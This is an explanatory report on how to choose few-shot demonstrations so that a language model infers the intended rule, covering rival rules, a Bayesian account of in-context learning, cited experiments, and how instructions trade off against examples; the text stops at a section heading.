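# Choosing few-shot demonstrations to specify what a language model should do

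## What demonstrations are and what it means to specify a task with them

A large language model is a program that continues text, so people can give it a task without programming it. They write a few solved cases followed by an unsolved one, and the model completes it. The solved cases are called demonstrations (also examples or shots), the unsolved case is the query, and the whole text is a few-shot prompt. The model adapts to the task from the prompt alone, without changing its weights, which are the numbers set during training. This is called in-context learning.

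Suppose a firm wants to sort its customer messages into two piles, A and B. A short prompt for the job might look like this:

```text
Sort each message into class A or class B.

Message: This is a disgrace. I want the missing part here by Friday!
Class: A

Message: Thank you, the lamp looks lovely in the hall.
Class: B

Message: Could you please send the form before 3 May?
Class:
```

The top line is an instruction, which is optional. The two demonstrations below it each pair an input (the message) with the desired output. In a classification task, the output is a label. The words "Message:" and "Class:" and the blank lines form a template that repeats for each case and marks where the answer goes. The query comes last, with its label missing.

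The writer of this prompt wants a message to go into A if and only if it names a deadline. The instruction doesn't state this rule, so the demonstrations have to convey it. To keep the task small enough to check by hand, we can assume that a message has only three yes-or-no features: whether it names a deadline, whether its tone is angry, and whether it mentions money. This gives eight kinds of message. The first demonstration is angry and names a deadline, and the second has none of the three features. The query is polite and names a deadline, so the intended answer is A.

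Prompts of this kind became standard after *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights. Until then, people usually adapted a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples or more. Brown and colleagues did not change GPT-3's weights. They compared zero-shot prompts (an instruction only), one-shot prompts and few-shot prompts. The few-shot prompts held as many demonstrations as fitted, 10 to 100, into GPT-3's context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. Some later windows are hundreds of times larger, so many-shot prompts can hold dozens to thousands of demonstrations.

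On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 got 14.4% right zero-shot, 25.3% with one demonstration and 41.5% few-shot. On TriviaQA, another such set, it improved much less, from 64.3% zero-shot to 71.2% few-shot. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike the text GPT-3 had trained on. They drew their demonstrations at random and did not study which ones to pick.

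### Target rules, rival rules and priors

Specifying a task by example means choosing demonstrations that lead the model to one rule and away from all others. The target rule is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the writer intends. A rival rule is a different mapping that also fits every demonstration. The prompt above allows at least one rival rule, "A if and only if the tone is angry", because its only A message is also its only angry one. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the company's Claude models, recommends varying examples enough that the model picks up no unintended pattern.

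The number of rival rules depends on the hypothesis class, which is the set of rules being considered. For the message task, the class could contain only the six rules that look at a single feature (A if the feature is present, or A if it is absent), or it could contain all 256 ways of sorting eight kinds of message into two piles. The version space is the set of rules in the class that get every demonstration right. The two demonstrations above leave two of the six rules, or 64 of the 256. Within a given class, the demonstrations specify the task when the target rule is the only one left in the version space.

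Nobody can write down the class of possible rules for a real language model. Real messages also differ in many ways, including length, spelling and politeness, and a rule could depend on any of these. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training small models on one known class of functions at a time. They define a model as able to learn a class in context if, for most functions in the class, it predicts the output for a new query from a list of input-output pairs.

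A rule's prior is how strongly the model favours it before seeing any demonstrations. Two rules can fit the demonstrations equally well and still have very different priors. The web has far more text sorted by sentiment than by deadline, so the angry-tone rule may well have the higher prior.

### The Bayesian reading

One formula ties these notions together. Write $D$ for the demonstrations $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, $x$ for the query, $y$ for a possible answer and $h$ for a rule:

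$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h \mid D), \qquad P(h \mid D) \propto P(h)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x_i, h)$$

The model's answer is a weighted average of the answers that the rules give. A rule's weight is its prior $P(h)$ times how well it fits the demonstrations, rescaled so that the weights add up to one. If a rule can only fit or fail, rules outside the version space get zero weight and those inside are weighted in proportion to their priors.

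Suppose only the deadline rule and the angry-tone rule remain, with invented priors of 0.2 and 0.8, and each rule produces its own label 95% of the time and the other label 5%. Both demonstrations in the prompt fit both rules equally well, so the weights don't change. For the polite query, the probability of A is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23, and the model answers B. Ten more angry messages with deadlines, all correctly labelled A, would leave that probability unchanged. One calm message with a deadline, labelled A, shifts the odds between the two rules from 1:4 to 19:4 and raises the probability of A to about 0.79. A second raises it to 0.94. On this account, a demonstration helps only if some rule that still has weight would have given it a different label.

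*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits the Bayesian reading to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their version integrates over "concepts", while the formula above sums over rules. A concept is the hidden structure that makes a document coherent. For example, a short biography tends to run from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer which concept underlies it, and Xie and colleagues argue that the model makes the same inference when the text is a prompt.

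Prompts put sentences together in ways that ordinary documents rarely do. For example, "Albert Einstein was German" followed by "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" contains a jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" that biographies rarely make. Their theorem shows that, despite such jumps, the prediction becomes the best possible one as demonstrations accumulate, provided that each demonstration carries more evidence for the intended concept over its competitors than the jumps can obscure.

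This account is an idealisation because the theorem assumes that training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple chain-like generators of text), that the language model reproduces this mixture exactly, and that the mixture includes the intended concept. Xie and colleagues tested the idea on small networks and an artificial dataset with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, as the theory predicts, but not when the prompts came from concepts outside the five. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, although order does not affect the product in the formula.

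Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this sort of discrepancy into a formal test. A model generates extra data points, adds them to the real ones, and then makes a prediction. A Bayesian predictor's answer should stay the same on average, because the generated points contain no new information. In three synthetic experiments with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this held for short generated sequences but failed in some settings as the sequences grew. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

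Newer models come closer to the Bayesian calculation, at least when they can reason before answering. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026), six models estimated an unknown mean from a few sample numbers and a prior stated in the prompt. With reasoning on, four of the six came very near the exact Bayesian answer. With reasoning off, none of the five models that allowed this setting made proper use of a very precise prior. The test favors the theory because the prompt gave the prior as a number, so a reasoning model could calculate the answer. Nobody can give a model its prior over message-sorting rules in this way. The formula is still useful for judging which demonstrations could matter, but it predicts a given model's exact probabilities poorly.

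### What a demonstration can convey

Demonstrations partly serve to convey the format of the answer. In LAMBADA, for example, a model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage itself indicates that the answer should be a single word that ends the sentence, so a model that continues the text also assigns probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank items and put solved ones in front. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot and 86.4% few-shot. A single demonstration lowered the zero-shot score to 72.5%, perhaps because one example is too few to reveal the pattern.

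A demonstration can also show which familiar task the writer means. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". GPT-3 had already learned this fact, so the demonstrations only had to make clear that the question was about nationality and not, for instance, occupation. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) call this task recognition in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. Under their strict definition, the model uses the inputs and the labels as two separate collections, so it makes no difference which label is paired with which input.

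The hardest thing for demonstrations to convey is a mapping the model did not already know. Pan and colleagues call picking up such a mapping "task learning", and the model can do it only from the way inputs are paired with labels. The sorting task requires task learning because the letters A and B have no connection to deadlines. If the firm had named its piles "urgent" and "can wait", the model might have managed mostly by recognizing a task it already knew. Whether wrong labels do any harm depends a good deal on whether the model is recognizing a task or learning one. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) divides what demonstrations convey slightly differently, into four parts: the mapping, the kind of input, the set of possible labels, and the format.

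Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from a prompt or recognises old ones. Garg and colleagues showed that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can learn new ones. They trained a small transformer on linear functions of 20 variables and tested it on functions it hadn't seen. Its error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40. Picking the best match from the 32 million functions in its training would have left an error of about 0.2, so recognising old functions can't explain the result. The new functions were still linear, like those in training, which may be why these models succeeded where Xie and colleagues' failed on unseen concepts. In language models, learning and recognising tasks seem to interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context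 Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

GPT-3 was a base model, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text. With such a model, the demonstrations do much to mark the text as a task. Developers train instruction-tuned models further, to follow the instructions in a prompt. They train reasoning models to write out their reasoning before the answer. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek started from a base model, collected thousands of examples of conversational thinking, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and more fine-tuning.

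Instruction tuning seems to help a model use demonstrations, though not in every case. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, giving each 32 demonstrations similar to the query. In all three families, the tuned versions were more accurate and kept better to the permitted outputs. Demonstrations affect base models inconsistently. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) gave five base models worked solutions to school mathematics and medical calculations and concluded that base models benefit too, but scores rose in only five of its ten comparisons. On the medical problems, Qwen3-8B rose from 52% to 72%, while Llama-3B fell from 62% to 46%.

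Demonstrations have hurt reasoning models in one study and helped in another. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models high-quality worked solutions to problems much like the one at hand. Every model did worse than with no demonstrations. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one worked solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The models often treated the new problem as the old one and copied steps from its solution. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by contrast, 30 demonstrations raised a reasoning model's score from 77% to 91% when it sorted Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment.

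The difference probably comes from what the examples had to convey. A competition problem already states its task in full, so a worked solution can only add a method, and the model has methods of its own. The line between a mildly and a strongly positive review is a convention, so someone has to show the model where it is. This fits OpenAI's advice for its reasoning models, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, to try without examples first, add a few if the requirements are complex, and make sure that they agree closely with the instructions.

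Anyone choosing demonstrations in late 2026 is probably choosing them for a reasoning model. Anthropic's newest Claude models always have reasoning on, and according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, developers who used to turn reasoning off must now set it to "low". Most controlled experiments on demonstrations used older models that answered without reasoning first, but demonstrations still work on recent models with little or no reasoning. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested three commercial models on navigating a hidden network of fruit names with reasoning off or low, and GPT-6.1 Terra passed 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations.

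### The steps of the job

The writer first lists the rival rules that the planned examples would also fit. A sentence of description can exclude some of these, which leaves the demonstrations to deal with the rest. The writer then works out on paper how many examples it takes to eliminate every remaining rival, and compares that with how many examples actually help real models, which can be a very different number. Picking the particular set is a problem in machine teaching, the study of how to choose training data so that a known learner ends up with a target rule with the least effort. The writer also has to decide how much care the labels need, and find out how much the results change when the examples are replaced or reordered. The last step is to test the model on probes, which are inputs for which the target rule and a rival give different answers, such as the polite request for a form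 before 3 May.

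## Finding the other rules that the examples would also fit

A writer who already has a rule in mind easily overlooks other rules that fit the same examples, so it helps to list them before picking any demonstrations. To do this by hand for the message task, we can describe each message with three digits, for deadline, anger and money in that order, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. The polite request for a form before 3 May is (1,0,0).

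Suppose the writer thinks the model might apply any of twelve rules. One is "always A". Seven put a message in A if it has a particular feature or every feature in a particular combination. The other four put a message in A if it has at least one feature from a particular set of two or three.

### Two pairs of examples and twelve rules

The obvious choice is a typical message from each class. "This is outrageous, refund my 40 euros by Friday!" is (1,1,1) and goes into A, while the thank-you note about the lamp is (0,0,0) and goes into B. A less obvious pair is "Could I have the key by Monday, please?", which is (1,0,0) and goes into A, and "You've overcharged me again. Shameful!", which is (0,1,1) and goes into B. The table shows the label each rule gives to each of the four messages. A rule fits a pair only if it labels both messages correctly.

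| A if the message has | (1,1,1), correct: A | (0,0,0), correct: B | Survives first pair | (1,0,0), correct: A | (0,1,1), correct: B | Survives second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| anything at all (always A) | A | A | no | A | A | no |
| a deadline (target) | A | B | yes | A | B | yes |
| an angry tone | A | B | yes | B | A | no |
| money | A | B | yes | B | A | no |
| deadline and anger | A | B | yes | B | B | no |
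| deadline and money | A | B | yes | B | B | no |
| anger and money | A | B | yes | B | A | no |
| all three | A | B | yes | B | B | no |
| deadline or anger | A | B | yes | A | A | no |
| deadline or money | A | B | yes | A | A | no |
| anger or money | A | B | yes | B | A | no |
| any of the three | A | B | yes | A | A | no |

The first pair removes only "always A" and leaves eleven rules, because every feature is present in the A message and absent from the B message. The second pair leaves only the target rule, because the deadline is the only feature present in its A message and the only one absent from its B message. The prompt at the start of the report, with (1,1,0) in A and (0,0,0) in B, leaves seven rules.

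The two messages in the second pair remove different rival rules. Three rivals are too narrow because they require a deadline and something else. They never put a message without a deadline into A, so only an A example can remove them. Four others, including "always A", are too broad. They accept every message with a deadline and some without, so no number of A examples will remove them.

All of this depends on the list, though, which has no rules about missing features. The second pair also fits "A if the tone is not angry" and "A if the message doesn't mention money". Either pair leaves 64 of the 256 possible rules, so the second pair is no better than the first by that count. The tone rule is a serious omission because it amounts to sorting by sentiment, with the pleasant messages in A. The first pair excludes it because that pair puts an angry message in A, so using all four messages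 would be safer than using the second pair alone.

### Which rule a model follows when several fit

Sentiment is worth checking for because language models have tended to favour it. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one prompt, every review labelled 1 was a positive film review and every review labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight per label. They then tested models on 1,200 inputs per experiment where the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews, so each answer showed which feature the model was using.

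They did this for four tasks, each time setting the dataset's own label against a series of alternatives:

- Sentiment of a review, against its source (film or restaurant site), length, final punctuation mark, capital letters, or the presence of the word "nice" or "food".
- Toxicity of a comment, against the gender, sexuality, religion or race it mentions, its length, or its capital letters.
- Entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), against the genre of the text, the overlap in words, the length of the second sentence, or a negation in it.
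- The yes-or-no answer to a question about a passage, against the question word, the structure of the question, the overlap in words, or the length of the passage.

The models were davinci, the base version of GPT-3, and text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version. Both had a strong bias towards sentiment over nearly every other feature, and neither had a clear bias on toxicity. On the two tasks with paired texts, the base model tended to follow the alternative feature, while the tuned model tended to follow the dataset's label. When the choice was between entailment and genre (government documents or fiction), davinci followed genre on 88% of the test inputs and text-davinci-002 on 29%.

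Si and colleagues then tried to push the models towards one feature or the other. They used meaningful label words ("positive" and "negative" in place of 1 and 0), added an instruction naming the feature, added a stock explanation after each demonstration, or replaced half of the 16 demonstrations with examples that only the intended feature fitted. The table shows how often the model followed the intended feature, averaged over tasks and features. The columns for the dataset's label leave out sentiment, which the models already preferred.

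| What changed in the prompt | Dataset's label: davinci | Dataset's label: text-davinci-002 | Alternative feature: davinci | Alternative feature: text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | 51.4% | 66.2% | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 41.1% | 71.3% | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanations | 53.9% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half the examples replaced | 52.4% | 68.5% | 65.5% | 51.6% |

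The bottom right figure is a problem for anyone hoping to specify a task by eliminating rival rules. Eight of the 16 demonstrations contradicted the rival rule, yet the tuned model followed the intended feature only about half the time. Under the Bayesian formula, with the 5% error rate assumed earlier, eight such examples would multiply the odds in favour of the intended rule by about 17 billion. The rival rule evidently still influenced the model, even though the demonstrations had removed it from the version space.

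Label words could have a larger effect than examples, but only for some features. They raised text-davinci-002's use of genre from 29% to 96% but did not help with length or word overlap, where accuracy fell slightly. Instructions had little effect on the base model.

These experiments date from January 2023, and OpenAI has long since replaced both models, but the general pattern has held up on much newer ones. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave two Qwen models, with 30 and 235 billion weights, country names to match with sports and company names to match with people. They drew the demonstrations either from ten ambiguous pairs, which several rules could explain, or from ten identifying pairs, which pointed much more strongly to one rule. On the sports task, going from two demonstrations to eight raised the larger model's accuracy from 42% to 60% with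 identifying pairs, but its accuracy fell from 27% to 20% with ambiguous ones. The two pools contained different countries, so some of the gap may not be due to ambiguity.

A second experiment by Tong and colleagues doesn't have this problem. They trained small transformers to work out from examples whether a hidden operation on two numbers (modulo 17) was addition, subtraction or multiplication. The example (0,0) → 0 fits all three, so it doesn't help distinguish them. After eight examples, the average error was 0.45 when a quarter of the examples distinguished the operations and the rest were (0,0), compared with 0.06 when all eight distinguished them.

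### When one example settles the matter

In some prompts, only one demonstration distinguishes the intended rule from another rule that fits the rest. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) built five tasks of this kind in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* In one, "like" with the name of a city gives True and "love" with the name of an animal gives False, so either the verb or the noun could decide the label. One further example, "like" with an animal giving True, shows that it is the verb. In another, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", which could mean adding two letters or doubling the number. An example that starts with three letters shows which rule is meant, because adding two gives five letters and doubling gives six.

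Leaving out the example that would distinguish between two rules shows which one a model follows by default. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, relied on the verb every time. When asked for one letter out of four, it chose the letter in a fixed position 98% of the time, rather than the letter that differed from the others. It doubled letters in about two thirds of cases and added them in the rest. I doubt many prompt writers would have guessed all of these defaults. Ye and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on each task beforehand, so the defaults may come partly from that training.

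The experiments were designed to test whether one can find the example a model relied on. One method is to delete each demonstration in turn and measure how the probability of the answer changes. This identified the deciding example 92% of the time on the add-or-double task, but only 50 to 56% of the time on the other four tasks. When the correct rule was also the model's default, removing the deciding example could leave the answer unchanged. A writer who shortens a prompt by removing examples that don't affect the answer may therefore delete the only one that excludes a competing rule, and find out only after switching to a model with different defaults.

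### Simple rules and familiar features

Simplicity is one guide for predicting the default without running the model. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, gave GPT-4 strings of bits whose label always matched both the first bit and the majority of three other bits. GPT-4 consistently copied the first bit. The researchers also trained small transformers on sequences in which the next symbol depended on either the last symbol or the last three. A rule based on three symbols can reproduce any rule based on one, but the networks used the one-symbol kind whenever it was enough and the three-symbol kind when it wasn't. A Bayesian predictor does the same, because a more flexible family of rules could have produced many other sequences and so gives less probability to the one observed.

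*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) measured a similar bias in language models, defining a rule's complexity as the number of logical operators in its shortest description. This bias would favour the rules with one feature on the list of twelve over the combinations. "Names a deadline" and "is angry" are equally short, so the choice between them has to depend on the model's familiarity with each feature.

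Familiarity matters most when all the examples are positive, as when someone pastes in four product descriptions and asks for a fifth like them. There are no B examples, so nothing excludes the rules that are too broad. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) studied how base models of 1 to 7 billion weights infer a category from positive examples alone. After a list of four members of a category such as birds or sports, the models gave other members a higher probability than non-members. To see how, the researchers tried to predict the change that the list caused inside the network from the average of the four words' own representations.

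One linear transformation, the same for every list, predicted this change well, scoring above 80% of the achievable maximum in most layers. A more flexible prediction that could adapt to each list did no better. The models seem to have learned which features usually matter when words have something in common, for example that being a bird usually matters more than having a vowel as the second letter. If this is right, a writer who gives only positive examples should expect the model to choose a generally useful feature over an unusual one, even when the unusual one is the target. However, the categories were mostly familiar, and Lepori and colleagues leave concepts invented for the occasion to later work.

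### Drawing up the list

The most systematic way to find rival rules is to vary one feature of a typical A message at a time. For example, the furious demand for 40 euros by Friday should stay A if it is made calm or if the money is removed, but should change to B if the deadline is removed. Every feature that can change without changing the label is the basis of a possible rival, and the altered message is an example that would exclude that rival. Of the twelve rules, only the deadline rule fits the original and its three variants, which also exclude the calm-tone rule. With real messages, the features to vary also include length, greeting, language and anything else that the planned A examples share.

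People don't naturally look for other rules that fit their examples. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a rule, and let them test other triples to work out what it was. The rule was any increasing sequence. Only six people were right the first time they announced a rule. Many had settled on something narrower, such as increasing even numbers, and tested triples that fit their guess. A prompt writer is in a similar position but has even less reason to look further, because the writer's own rule is correct and every example confirms it.

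In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models play Wason's game and found that they, too, mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) found that models that tested this way were much less likely to discover the rule. Jhaveri and colleagues tried two prompts based on remedies from psychology. One told the model to take a property of its last triple and build a new triple with the opposite property. The other told it to track two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. Among models that reasoned before answering, the two prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. The second prompt was unreliable for models that answered directly, and Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 33% to 10%.

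A model can help list the other rules that fit the examples if the request is specific. Asking for several different rules that fit every example, and for a message on which each pair of rules would lead to different responses, works better than asking "What is the rule here?", which tends to produce one guess.

Even then, the examples may have little effect on the model's answer. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, asked GPT-4o for rules that distinguish, for example, funny Reddit posts from unfunny ones or genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They scored each rule by how well it classified new cases. The best rules averaged 68.6% accuracy over five tasks, both with 30 labelled demonstrations in the prompt and with none. Swapping the labels, so that funny posts were labelled unfunny and vice versa, mostly changed the accuracy by less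 than 3 percentage points. Nine human judges who compared rules for three of the tasks slightly preferred those written without demonstrations.

This is a problem for scientific discovery, which Liu and colleagues had in mind, but it partly helps with listing rivals, since the rules that a model proposes from its prior are the ones most likely to compete with the target. Their prompts described the task, so the model could draw on what it already associated with that task. I would leave the description out, use neutral labels, and ask the same model that will do the sorting.

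The third source of rival rules is past errors. If the firm has already sorted messages with an earlier prompt, each misfiled message is a clue to a rule that the model followed instead, though a given error can be hard to interpret. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with inputs numbered 1 to 16. The rule "label 1 from 4 upwards" fits every observation except two, both at input 15. These could be noise, a quirk of input 15, or a sign that the true rule is an interval that ends at 14. Input 16 would distinguish the quirk from the interval, but it hasn't been observed, and the exact calculation gives the interval a probability of 0.71 and the quirk 0.21.

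An ideal learner in their setting starts considering intervals when the mistakes this would prevent on unseen inputs, over the time remaining, outweigh the effort, not as soon as intervals become the most probable explanation. The same reasoning applies to a misfiled message. Adding it to the prompt as a demonstration deals with that message and perhaps a few like it. Working out a new rival rule and choosing an example that rules it out takes longer, but is worth the trouble if many future messages would go wrong in the same way.

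Li and colleagues also tested language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models' predictions for new inputs shifted after they saw the unexplained labels. But when the models had to decide from the history alone whether to pay for a richer set of rules, they made the same choice whatever the history contained. This is some reason to trust a model's answers on test messages over its own description of which rules it is considering.

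Nobody can list every rule that a language model might infer from a set of examples. Any two messages have countless things in common, and a person will think first of the features that stand out to people. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) showed people and GPT-3-era models two labelled sentences that differed both in whether they contained a proper noun and in whether they contained a negation, without saying which feature determined the label. When it was negation, people were right every time, apparently because "not" stands out to human readers. The models had no such preference. A writer who finds negation the obvious rule could easily leave proper nouns off the list, and the model might be using them.

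## Deciding what to describe and what to demonstrate

A single sentence can remove more rival rules than a handful of examples. "Put a message in A if and only if it names a deadline" excludes the other eleven rules on the list of twelve, as well as any rivals that nobody thought to list. By contrast, either pair of demonstrations in the previous section still allowed 64 of the 256 possible rules.

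However, a description may leave part of the rule open. For example, it may not settle whether "as soon as you can" or "before my sister's wedding" counts as a deadline. The writer could keep adding clauses, but adding a few labelled borderline messages may be quicker, and people can often sort such cases more easily than they can define them. A description may also be wrong, perhaps because the firm changed its policy last year and nobody updated the instruction.

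Nguyen and colleagues, who tested models on combining a stated prior with sample numbers, built a theory around these two weaknesses. They treat a description as a prior over tasks. Its reliability is the probability that it describes the right task, and its specificity is how little uncertainty about the task remains if it does. They then ask how many demonstrations a description can replace.

### The exchange rate between descriptions and demonstrations

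The answer is the description's effective sample size, or ESS, a term from Bayesian statistics. If a description plus 10 demonstrations gives predictions as accurate as 25 demonstrations alone, its ESS at that point is 15. In general, write $R^{\text{desc}}(n)$ for the average error with the description and $n$ demonstrations, and $R^{\text{base}}(n)$ for the error with $n$ demonstrations only:

$$\mathrm{ESS}_n = n^* - n, \quad \text{where } R^{\text{base}}(n^*) = R^{\text{desc}}(n)$$

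Nguyen and colleagues replace sorting with linear regression to work this out exactly. The task is a list $w$ of $d$ hidden numbers. Each demonstration pairs a list $x$ of $d$ random inputs with the output $w \cdot x$ plus noise of variance 1. A description gives a guess for each hidden number. If the description is about the right task, each true number varies around its guess with variance $1/c$, so a larger $c$ means a more specific description.

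For a fully reliable description and a predictor that knows almost nothing else about the task, the calculation takes three steps:

1. With the description alone, each hidden number contributes an error of $1/c$, which makes $d/c$ in total.
2. With $t$ demonstrations and no description, the average error is $d/(t-d-1)$, provided that $t$ is greater than $d+1$.
3. The two errors are equal when $t = c+d+1$, which is therefore the ESS before any demonstrations.

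With five hidden numbers and $c=100$, the description leaves an error of 5/100 = 0.05. Demonstrations alone reach the same error when 5/(t − 6) = 0.05, which takes 106 demonstrations. If the inputs tested every direction of the task equally, 100 would be enough. Random inputs test some directions less than others, so six more are needed to compensate.

Such a description loses a little value as demonstrations accumulate, and is worth 103 demonstrations after the first 100. A partial description can gain value. One that covers only three of the five hidden numbers is worth about 3 demonstrations at first, because the error from the other two dominates. After 100 demonstrations have narrowed those two down, it is worth 44. Most real instructions are partial, so the partial case is probably the better model for them.

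### When the description may be wrong

Now suppose that the same description has a reliability $p$ of 0.9. In one case out of ten it belongs to some other task and has no bearing on this one. Without demonstrations, nothing distinguishes the bad case from the good ones, so the best a predictor can do is to multiply every guess by 0.9. If each hidden number has a variance of 10 before any information arrives (written $\tau_0^2$), the average error is

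$$d\left[(1-p^2)\,\tau_0^2 + \frac{p^2}{c}\right] = 5\,(0.19 \times 10 + 0.81 \times 0.01) \approx 9.5$$

The reliable description leaves an error of 0.05, compared with 50 when there is no description. About 9 of the 9.5 units of error come from the one case in ten where the description is irrelevant. Four or five demonstrations alone do equally well; the exact effective sample size (ESS) is 4.7, down from 106.

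Adding detail to a description hardly helps if the description is only 90% reliable. Going from $c=1$ to $c=100$ raises the ESS of a reliable description from 5.9 to 106, but raises the ESS of a 90% reliable one only from 4.1 to 4.7. The extra detail reduces the error only in the nine cases out of ten where the description is right, and the error there was already small.

Demonstrations restore much of the description's value because they show whether it fits. If the outputs are close to what the guesses imply, the predictor can rely on the description almost completely, and if they are far off, it can ignore the description. The first few demonstrations make little difference because they don't yet identify the task, but the ESS reaches 18.5 after eight and 83.5 after a hundred. A vague but reliable description can start with the same ESS of 4.7 and be worth less than half a demonstration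 by then, because it has no further detail for the demonstrations to confirm.

If a detailed instruction may be inaccurate, it needs some examples alongside it, even if the detail seems to make them unnecessary.

### How well language models use a description

Language models may fall well short of an ideal predictor. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the demonstrations were numbers scattered with a standard deviation of 60 around an unknown mean. The description was a sentence stating, for example, that the mean came from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 10. Such a sentence specifies the mean as precisely as (60/10)² = 36 demonstrations. In a second version, the prompt added that the sentence had a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it was wrong, the mean could be any whole number from 100 to 999 with equal probability.

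The table gives the median ESS after one, two and four demonstrations. The ideal predictor scores 34.6 in the first version and 5.0 in the second.

| Model | Reliable, no reasoning | Reliable, reasoning | 10% chance of error, no reasoning | 10% chance of error, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 28 | not tested | 3.2 |
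| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.5 | 34 | not tested | not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.7 | 24 | not tested | not tested |

With reasoning, Qwen3.5 9B and gpt-oss-20b stopped improving after about 32 demonstrations, so no number of demonstrations alone matched what they achieved with the description. The figures for these two models therefore use the ideal predictor's error curve for comparison.

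The models with reasoning could have done well just because the precise descriptions also contained better guesses. To check, Nguyen and colleagues gave the same guesses with a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10. This lowers the ideal ESS to 13.7, and the ESS of GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma with reasoning fell to between 11 and 14, so they were using the stated precision. In the version with a 10% chance of error, a predictor that never revises the 90% probability that the sentence is true gets an ESS of only 0.3, so the reasoning models must have used the numbers to judge whether it was true.

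This skill depends on exact wording. When the prompt gave the mean as "about" one value, "give or take" another, Haiku 5.5 often just repeated the first value. In one condition, it gave the description a weight of 0.72 after four demonstrations, when the correct weight was 0.20. Everyday instructions are usually worded more like "give or take" than like a specification of a normal distribution, so the results in the table are probably close to the best a writer can expect.

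Another experiment, which resembles the message task, used descriptions in ordinary words. Each message had six yes-or-no properties, such as whether it requests a payment or concerns travel. Each rule was based on two properties, required each to be present or absent, and sent a message to folder A only if both conditions held. There are 60 such rules. A broad note that travel is one of the two properties leaves 20 possible rules. A specific note that messages in folder A must request a payment and that travel is the other property leaves 2.

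Without any sorted messages as examples, the broad note doesn't improve predictions. It eliminates two thirds of the rules, but exactly a quarter of the remaining rules send any given message to A, the same share as before. The note starts to affect predictions only once there are examples, and even after four, it helps less than two more examples would.

The specific note is worth 3.7 demonstrations on its own and 11.4 once there are two sorted messages. The value rises because the note leaves open whether travel must be present or absent, and any sorted message that requests a payment settles this. With two sorted messages and reasoning, the note was worth 9.9 demonstrations for Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 for GPT-6 Sol. Without reasoning, the value for GPT-6 Sol was 13.5 because the model learned so slowly from examples that it would have needed many to replace the note. The higher value doesn't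 indicate better performance, since the model's error with the note was nearly five times the ideal.

### Whether examples still help current models

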